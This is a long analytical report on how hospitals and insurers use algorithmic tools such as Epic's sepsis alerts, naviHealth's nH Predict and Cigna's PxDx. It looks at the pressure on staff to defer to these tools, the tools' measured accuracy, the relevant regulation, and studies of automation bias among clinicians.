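An alert flagged one of Beebe's patients for sepsis. She was sure it was wrong and thought the algorithm had failed to account for the patient's leukemia. By her account, hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once the software flagged a patient. She would have needed a doctor's approval to override the alert, and she said she could have faced discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this exposed him to a risk of infection and could add to his costs. The test came back negative for sepsis.

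UC Davis disputes her description of the rules. It told the *Journal* that algorithms are a starting point for assessment and that protocols such as drawing blood after a sepsis alert are recommended but not required. It also said nurses don't face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". The hospital said a nurse who feels strongly that a protocol makes no sense for a patient should use her clinical judgment and contact the physician.

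| | Beebe's account | UC Davis's account |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the protocol after an alert | Nurses must follow it | Recommended, not required |
| What a nurse should do if she disagrees | Get a doctor's approval to override | Use her judgment and contact the physician |
| Discipline | Possible if she is wrong | Only for something blatantly against standards of care |

In both accounts, the nurse contacts a doctor. The accounts differ on whether she needs the doctor's approval to skip the test, and therefore on who can override the alert. If she needs approval, drawing the blood may be quicker on a busy night than reaching a doctor by phone.

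Both sides could be sincere. A hospital can call a protocol "recommended" in its policy while ward supervisors treat it as compulsory, and nurses learn the rule from their supervisors. The hospital's exception for discipline could also worry a careful nurse, because if she skips a sepsis test, she can't be sure that her manager won't later call the decision blatantly wrong, especially if the patient gets worse. The written protocol and the hospital's disciplinary records would help settle the disagreement. The published accounts establish only that Beebe drew the blood, that the test was negative and that she believed she had little choice.

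Drawing the blood may have been reasonable even though the result was negative. Leukemia and its treatment leave patients very vulnerable to infection, and because a missed infection could be fatal, a doctor might reasonably order a test that will probably be negative. The test also carried much less risk than the fluids in Hart's case. Beebe's stronger complaint is that she had to act without knowing why the software had flagged her patient.

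She had reason to doubt it. In the nurses' union magazine, National Nurses United (2024), she says that the hospital's Epic alerts often flag the wrong patients and that she has sent people to intensive care without any alert going off. Her ward may be particularly hard for the software. Epic's model did worse in centres with more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

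UC Davis has since turned down another alert system, a chest-worn sensor called BioButton. The hospital tried it on its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 and decided against adopting it after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that managers had few clear answers when nurses asked how quickly they should respond. Beebe also says that nurses noticed the sickest patients much faster than the device did.

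### How often Epic's alerts are right

The best-known test of Epic's original sepsis model is now dated. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis.

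For every 1,000 admissions, this works out as follows:

- 66 patients had sepsis.
- The software flagged 181 patients.
- 22 of the flagged patients had sepsis, and 159 did not.
- The software missed 44 patients with sepsis.

(With the study's rounded sepsis rate of 7%, the same calculation gives 70 cases, 180 alerts, about 23 correct and 47 missed.)

The positive predictive value was therefore 12%, so staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Correct alerts often didn't help because doctors had already started treatment. The model identified only 183 patients who had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. For every 1,000 admissions, it produced 181 alerts and identified about five such patients.

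The researchers also reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

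Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. A 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi tested version 2 on about 35,000 emergency department visits and found an AUC of 0.90. The largest evaluation so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems.

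Version 2 was clearly better than the original on the same patients, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers set each hospital system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested version 2 at three hospitals near Boston that had not tuned it. They ran it without showing staff the alerts and used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

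The table converts the results of all three studies into numbers per 1,000 hospital visits. For version 2, it rounds the number of patients flagged to the nearest five.

| Hospitals | Epic version | Sepsis cases | Patients flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2018–19 | Original | 66 | 181 | 22 | 44 | 12% |
| University of Michigan, 2024–25 | Version 2 | 41 | 190 | 25 | 16 | 13% |
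| Oregon Health & Science University | Version 2 | 64 | 150 | 39 | 25 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | Version 2 | 35 | 85 | 21 | 14 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | Version 2 | 18 | 55 | 11 | 7 | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine, Boston area | Version 2, not tuned | 33 | 140 | 20 | 13 | 14.5% |

The two Michigan rows aren't directly comparable because the studies defined sepsis differently and set different thresholds. In the version 2 rows, the threshold needed to catch the same share of cases varied by hospital, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Michigan's figures also leave out 30% of its sepsis cases, mostly because these patients met the definition within an hour of arrival, before they had the blood count the model needs to make a reliable prediction.

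At every hospital, roughly three-quarters or more of the flagged patients did not have sepsis, so a nurse who doubts an alert is usually right. A nurse who dismissed every alert would also usually be right, but she would miss every case that the software caught. The figures support a rule that someone must examine each flagged patient, but they are a poor basis for requiring staff to treat patients without examining them.

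Staff may also see many more alerts than these figures suggest, because the software rescores each patient every 15 minutes and can flag the same person repeatedly. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted individual alerts and found that hospitals received 21 to 35 for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues looked eight hours ahead and found 24 false alerts for every true one.

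Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a while after the first. In their simulation, an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues tested the same interval, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence a later alert that would have mattered. Their result comes from one hospital system with an untuned model and has not yet been peer reviewed, but a hospital that plans to silence alerts should check whether it would lose useful ones.

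A strict protocol can also make the software look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and as having sepsis if there were also signs of organ failure. If a hospital requires cultures and antibiotics after every alert, a patient whose organs are failing for another reason could count as a correct prediction because staff obeyed the alert. The researchers acknowledge this risk. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched models, which suggests the problem was small in their study, though all four hospitals had already been using the original model.

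### The case for a quick response

Better evidence for alerts comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes after Implementation of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System for Sepsis* (Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports on 590,736 patients monitored at five hospitals and focuses on 6,877 with sepsis whom the software flagged before they received antibiotics.

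When an alert appeared, a doctor or other prescriber could evaluate the patient and confirm or dismiss the alert. The researchers compared patients whose alert was confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was not. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or about 19% lower in relative terms.

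That would be a large benefit if the quick response caused it, but quick responses weren't assigned at random. Clinicians may have confirmed the clearest cases fastest, and patients with confusing symptoms may have been more likely to die whatever anyone did. Slow responses may also have been more common on overstretched wards, where other care suffers too. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences the hospital recorded. The main comparison also left out patients who didn't have sepsis, so it can't measure the downsides of false alarms.

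The TREWS results don't support following alerts automatically either. In a companion study of the same five hospitals, Henry and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed only 38% of those they evaluated. Any benefit from the system came in hospitals where clinicians could reject alerts and often didn't confirm them. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that version 2 of Epic's software generally performs less well than the published results for TREWS, so these figures don't transfer directly to Epic's software.

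Randomised trials avoid the problem of comparing unlike patients. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran one with 598 patients in an emergency department. For half of them, staff saw a sepsis flag and a pharmacist received a notification. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks.

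*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) reports a much larger trial, with 60,055 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The wards switched on electronic alerts in a random order. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with the alerts. The alerts used a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, with no machine learning, so the trial is better evidence for screening in general than for any AI product.

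Together, these studies are good evidence that hospitals should have alerts and that staff should respond to them quickly. None compared a rule requiring staff to treat flagged patients with a rule requiring staff to examine them. An employer who cites this research to justify punishing staff who override alerts is claiming more than the studies show.

### How common the pressure is

Hart and Beebe are only two nurses, and journalists tend to hear from people with a grievance. Surveys suggest that others share their experience but can't establish how many.

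National Nurses United, the union behind the magazine that interviewed Beebe, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were against patients' interests. Of these nurses, 31% said they weren't allowed to override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 17% said they could override it. This means about 7% of all the nurses surveyed had met a prompt they thought harmful and could not override it, and another 8% had needed permission. The union campaigns for a legal right to override AI, so it has an interest in the result.

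In a more recent poll, the market research company Black Book Research questioned 202 nurses in August 2026. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. Other answers suggest why: 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, 58% spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff, and 51% said their employer used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching. About half used workarounds to reduce alerts, and a third said they were less willing to report a near miss.

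This is a small commercial poll. Even if the 202 nurses were a random sample, the margin of error on the 38% would be about plus or minus seven percentage points, and the error would be larger if unhappy nurses were more likely to respond. The questions also covered AI in general, including tools for staffing and documentation, so the figure doesn't measure how nurses feel about sepsis alerts specifically. Feeling unsafe doesn't prove that an employer has punished anyone, but it can still change what a nurse does at the bedside, because she has to decide before she knows how her manager will react.

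Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the *Journal* that newer nurses, by contrast, often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

A milder rule at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider based in California, can still take up nurses' time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at its hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. He estimates that about half are false. In National Nurses United's magazine, he said he could spend close to an hour following up on false alerts, because he has to call the attending physician and then both must write a report. He would rather spend that time with patients he knows are very sick, whom he finds by asking other nurses who they are worried about. Kaiser says its tools support clinicians, decisions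 remain with care teams, and it tests the systems rigorously and monitors them continuously.

Kaiser's rule, as Mitchell describes it, requires staff to look at the patient but lets them decide on treatment. If he is right that half the alerts are correct, they are far more reliable than Epic's sepsis alerts were in any hospital where researchers tested them, so requiring staff to check them seems reasonable. Mitchell mainly objects to the time this takes, and Kaiser could address much of that objection by shortening the report for a false alarm or by giving the rapid-response team more staff.

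## How do performance targets make reviewers follow an algorithm?

A performance target covers many patients, whereas a hospital protocol tells a nurse what to do about one. The employer compares a worker's decisions with the software's output over a month or a year. She can depart from any single recommendation, but she will miss the target if she does so often.

The best-documented example is naviHealth, which insurers hire to manage patients' care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought it in 2020. Much of the evidence comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, who obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees in 2023. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their articles.

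NaviHealth's clients sell Medicare Advantage plans, a publicly funded but privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. An older patient who has broken a hip may go from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that also provides therapy. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days there after a three-day hospital stay. A private insurer saves money if the patient leaves sooner, and the patient may benefit too. Most people would rather be at home, where the risk of infection is lower, and some nursing homes have kept patients longer than necessary for profit.

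### From a forecast to an end date

NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay. A care coordinator enters the patient's diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation, then uses drop-down menus to answer questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon and how much help he needs to get to the toilet. The software finds similar patients in a database of six million and produces a six-page report on the patient's mobility, cognition and care needs, with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date.

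The estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days. Security Health Plan, her insurer and a naviHealth client, stopped paying on day 17. According to her medical notes, she couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

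This kind of estimate is based on an average, so it will be too short for many patients, especially the sickest. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that length of stay isn't a biological variable. Some people leave a nursing home because they can't pay or have poor insurance, and the software learns from their stays too. NaviHealth couldn't point to any peer-reviewed study that compared its forecasts with what happened to patients.

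The care coordinator gathers the records, runs the forecasting software and decides whether to ask for more time or recommend that payment end. A medical director, who is a physician, makes the final decision. On paper, this is an approval arrangement, because the company can't deny payment until a physician agrees. But it divides Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight between the coordinator, who knows the patient, and the medical director, who has the power to decide.

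The arrangement fails if the medical director doesn't read what the coordinator writes. In 2021, coordinators complained that a physician kept rejecting their recommendations for longer stays. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trains its physicians to read every document.

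According to STAT, NaviHealth also told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the algorithm projected. Coordinators had to discuss the date on the first visit and again a day or two before a denial, and managers audited the records of these conversations. If a nurse at the nursing home argued that a patient wasn't safe to leave, a training document told coordinators to point out that the forecast already allowed for severity and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

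A coordinator who agreed with the date therefore only had to keep to the schedule, while one who disagreed had to make a case to a physician who might refuse it and then explain the extra days to a manager.

### The 3% and 1% targets

In 2022, naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days that the nH Predict software projected. In 2023, it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The company calculated this across all of a coordinator's patients. If the software projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays could be no more than 101 days.

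One coordinator whom STAT observed had 27 patients. If the software projected 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days. A 3% target would allow almost 14 extra days, but a 1% target would allow fewer than five. Under the 1% target, a single patient who caught pneumonia and needed another week would exceed the allowance, and the coordinator would then need other patients to leave sooner than projected.

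The two targets may not be directly comparable. The 2023 target included "short stays", in which patients quickly returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, while the 2022 document didn't mention them. If naviHealth left them out in 2022, including them would have made the 1% target somewhat easier to meet.

Former employees told STAT that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only one who gave her name, said naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload.

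Appeals counted against coordinators too. An appeal typically added several days to a stay, and Lynch said her supervisor told her that too many of her patients were appealing. Another former coordinator said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so the company could start another review. NaviHealth said it may issue repeated denials because an obstacle to discharge is gone or it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

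UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. It describes the tool as a guide that helps families and providers plan, and says medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson also said that supervisors would look into the reasons if a coordinator missed the target, and that they would not apply it to an individual patient's care.

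The company's description and the internal documents leave little doubt that the target existed. It is less clear how harshly managers enforced it, because the evidence is mainly what a few former employees told reporters. Even if medical directors made every denial, the target could still have influenced their decisions, because they worked from records and recommendations prepared by coordinators who had to meet it.

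Hitting the target doesn't show that the forecasts were right. If payment stops on day 17, a patient who can't afford to stay will leave then, whether or not he has recovered, and his stay will match the forecast.

### The class action

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. In November 2023, his estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*), alleging that it had used nH Predict in place of medical professionals.

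In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law overrode most of the claims (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025). He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs say it broke that promise. The court therefore has to decide who or what made the decisions, a narrower question than whether the targets were acceptable.

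The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on March 9, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, though not its source code, and on whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. These records may include evidence of the targets and could confirm or contradict the former employees' accounts.

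The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This increase fits the plaintiffs' allegation, although other changes at the company could have contributed.

The plaintiffs say they overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the claims review they were promised. UnitedHealth wanted to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The patients' lawyers objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that this defence came too late.

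In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of September 1, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add it, gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts, and asked both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines. Under the earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to certify a class, and the case was to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may now change. The court has not yet ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

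### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

According to the law firm AGG, the complaint alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that insurers or outside reviewers reversed. It excludes denials that nobody appealed, which are nearly all denials by the complaint's figures.

Better data come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Prior authorization means that an insurer must approve care before it will pay. In June 2024, 19 companies with about 86% of Medicare Advantage members denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those, according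 to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians who work in long-term care.

The table applies both sets of figures to 10,000 denials. It assumes that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right.

| | Lokken complaint | Inspector general, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20 | 1,800 |
| Overturned | 18 | 1,710 |
| Upheld | 2 | 90 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,200 |
| Error rate if all unappealed denials were right | 0.18% | 17.1% |
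| Error rate if all unappealed denials were wrong | 99.98% | 99.1% |

The complaint's figures are therefore compatible with almost any error rate. The inspector general's figures rule out a very low rate, at least for admissions, but are consistent with a wide range of higher ones.

People who appeal aren't a random sample. They may have the strongest cases, which would make the error rate lower among denials that nobody appealed. But some patients don't appeal because they are too ill or have no family to help, and they may need the care most. Independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of all denials to find the real error rate. Even then, some reversals wouldn't reflect a mistake, for instance if a nursing home sent a missing record only after the denial.

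The 0.2% figure may not describe naviHealth's patients either. OPB, citing federal data, reported the same appeal rate for the 49 million denials that insurers issued in 2021. The inspector general's 18% is about 90 times as high, but it concerns requests to enter a nursing home, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying for a stay that had already begun.

Insurers reversed 95% of the denials that people appealed. AHIP, the insurers' association, objects that the inspector general ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of nursing-home care, according to Connole. Such variations might justify checking requests carefully, but they don't explain why insurers reversed so many denials.

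### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A naviHealth coordinator who knew that a patient needed more time could still have a reason not to say so. Cigna, another large insurer, had a system in which its doctors never saw the patient's records, according to former employees.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular conditions, and software flags claims that don't match. Former employees said the company's medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

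Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica took the average from internal company documents and didn't show the calculation. At that rate, 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 claims at once, so the average doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds.

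Cigna's monthly scorecards show that one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim, which isn't enough to read a patient's history.

The scorecards showed how quickly each director cleared cases, though ProPublica doesn't report a required number for PxDx. For prior authorization, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed an expected time of four minutes per request, according to a later ProPublica story reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Medical directors complained to a colleague that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

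Cigna called the original report "biased and incomplete". It said it built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. According to Cigna, PxDx reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. Cigna's patients still get a bill, whereas naviHealth's patients may have to leave a nursing home when payment stops.

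Nick van Terheyden, a physician, got a $350 bill after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test, which had confirmed that he had a deficiency. Cigna rejected his first appeal because he had no previously documented deficiency, and paid only after an outside doctor found the test necessary. Few patients pursue an appeal that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal a PxDx denial.

Patients have sued Cigna in federal court in California over automated denials. On October 30, 2026, they asked the court to certify a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

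### Do the rules limit targets?

Medicare Advantage insurers must already assess each patient individually. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge ruled that nursing-home patients are entitled to an individual assessment of their need for therapy, and that Medicare's contractors can't deny claims using unauthorised blanket rules. Since 2024, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has applied the same principle to software. Insurers must base decisions on the specific patient's circumstances, and can't rely on an algorithm that doesn't account for them. CMS told STAT that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay, but can't end care on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician has to reassess the patient first.

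The CMS rule governs the grounds for a denial, and a staff target won't appear among them. The rule doesn't limit such targets, set a minimum time for review or regulate how insurers pay reviewers. A medical director can cite Medicare's criteria in every letter while the coordinators who prepare the files try to stay within 1% of the forecast. Toby Edelman of the Center for Medicare Advocacy argues that writing an algorithm into performance goals itself violates *Fox v. Bowen*. That seems plausible if managers enforced the target as the former employees describe, but naviHealth says its physicians assess patients individually.

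The inspector general's data come from June 2024, five months after the rule took effect. Insurers were still issuing many denials that they reversed on appeal, but the data don't show how many of those denials involved an algorithm.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, limits how insurers can use AI to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not base its determination solely on group data or deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, after considering the patient's history, individual circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation.

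PxDx, as former employees describe it, would be hard to defend under SB 1120, because doctors can't consider a patient's history without opening it. NaviHealth's target would be easier to defend, because the law doesn't regulate performance targets or bonuses. It also sets no minimum review time, so a doctor who opened a file for thirty seconds could claim to have considered it. The law probably wouldn't help patients like Lokken even in California, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage.

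WISeR, a CMS pilot program that began on January 1, 2026, introduces AI-assisted prior authorization for certain services in traditional Medicare. It covers six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington), according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that private companies review the requests with their own algorithms, but licensed clinicians must finalise any denial.

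CMS pays these companies a percentage of the savings from reduced spending, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). NaviHealth originally offered insurers a similar deal to share the savings. CMS believes the companies have an incentive to make the right decision the first time. It monitors denials, and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the program if it finds deficiencies. In Medicare Advantage, CMS can fine insurers that break the rules or stop them enrolling new members, but STAT reported that the fines usually matter little to an insurer's finances and that enrolment bans are rare. WISeR's penalty may have more effect because it reduces the same payment that rewards savings. But a wrongful denial saves money if nobody challenges it, so the penalty will work only if CMS also checks denials that patients didn't appeal. The requirement for a clinician doesn't limit the targets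 a company may set for that clinician or guarantee a minimum time for each case.

The companies are supposed to answer requests within 72 hours. Records obtained by EFF, a digital rights group, show that they missed this deadline for a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. According to Sen. Cantwell's office, approvals at the University of Washington's medical system slowed to between 15 and 20 days, from one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones. These early figures come from critics of the program, and they don't measure whether the decisions were correct or how often clinicians disagreed with the software.

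CMS reprimanded one of the six companies about six months after the launch, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. In June 2026, members of Congress complained in a letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026) that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the program.

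## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Reviewers catch some of a machine's errors and follow others, including errors they would have avoided on their own. Cigna's batch denials can't show how well doctors catch errors, because a doctor who never opens a file can't spot mistakes in it. Researchers have run experiments with doctors who could read and consider the case, and reject the software's suggestion without asking anyone.

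### Two abilities behind one score

A useful reviewer rejects wrong advice and accepts correct advice. Doing only one of these is easy. A doctor can avoid all the software's errors by rejecting everything it produces, which also means getting no help from it, or can get all its help by accepting everything, including the errors.

An average accuracy score combines the ability to catch the software's errors with the ability to accept its correct outputs. Suppose the software is right about 90 of 100 patients. One doctor accepts every output and gets 90 patients right. Another corrects all ten errors but overrides ten correct outputs, so she also gets 90 right. The score doesn't show that only the second doctor protects patients from the software's errors.

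Reviewers' average accuracy becomes a worse measure of oversight as the software improves. If the software is right about 99 patients in 100, a doctor who approves everything unread is also right 99% of the time. Researchers measuring oversight therefore have to look separately at the cases where the software was wrong, and they often plant errors to get enough of them.

### Mammograms and knee scans

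In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
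|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, accepts that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to bad advice. He doesn't think it shows how large the effect is in routine screening, because no patient's care depended on the answers and nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than with a system in clinical use.

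The problem looks milder in a study of knee scans. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn ligament on MRI scans, with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI, a figure that Bauer cites as evidence that the EU's oversight rules can fail. But AI raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, so their error rate fell from 12.8% to 3.6%, and errors from automation bias occurred in only about 1.6% of readings with AI.

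### Doctors and language models

Since 2025, several trials have tested language models, which give doctors a diagnosis in fluent prose, where older tools gave a score or a mark on an image. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

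About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians whose ChatGPT recommendations contained no planted errors scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That gap is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the physicians given bad advice must have scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

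Every participant could consult ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. Every participant had also taken the course, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial doesn't show whether the training helped. It shows only that 20 hours of training didn't fully protect these physicians from the flawed advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded each physician's answer before showing any advice, which makes it possible to measure both abilities. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could then change their own.

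Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts allow a fuller breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) in which CORA was wrong. Those who started with a wrong answer switched to the correct one in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) in which CORA gave it. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians used CORA's advice selectively and did not simply defer to it.

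CORA's errors look harder to catch if one counts all of them. Physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions CORA got wrong, or about a third. Reviewers are unlikely to catch an error when they don't know the answer themselves. In the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, no physician reached the right answer after seeing CORA's.

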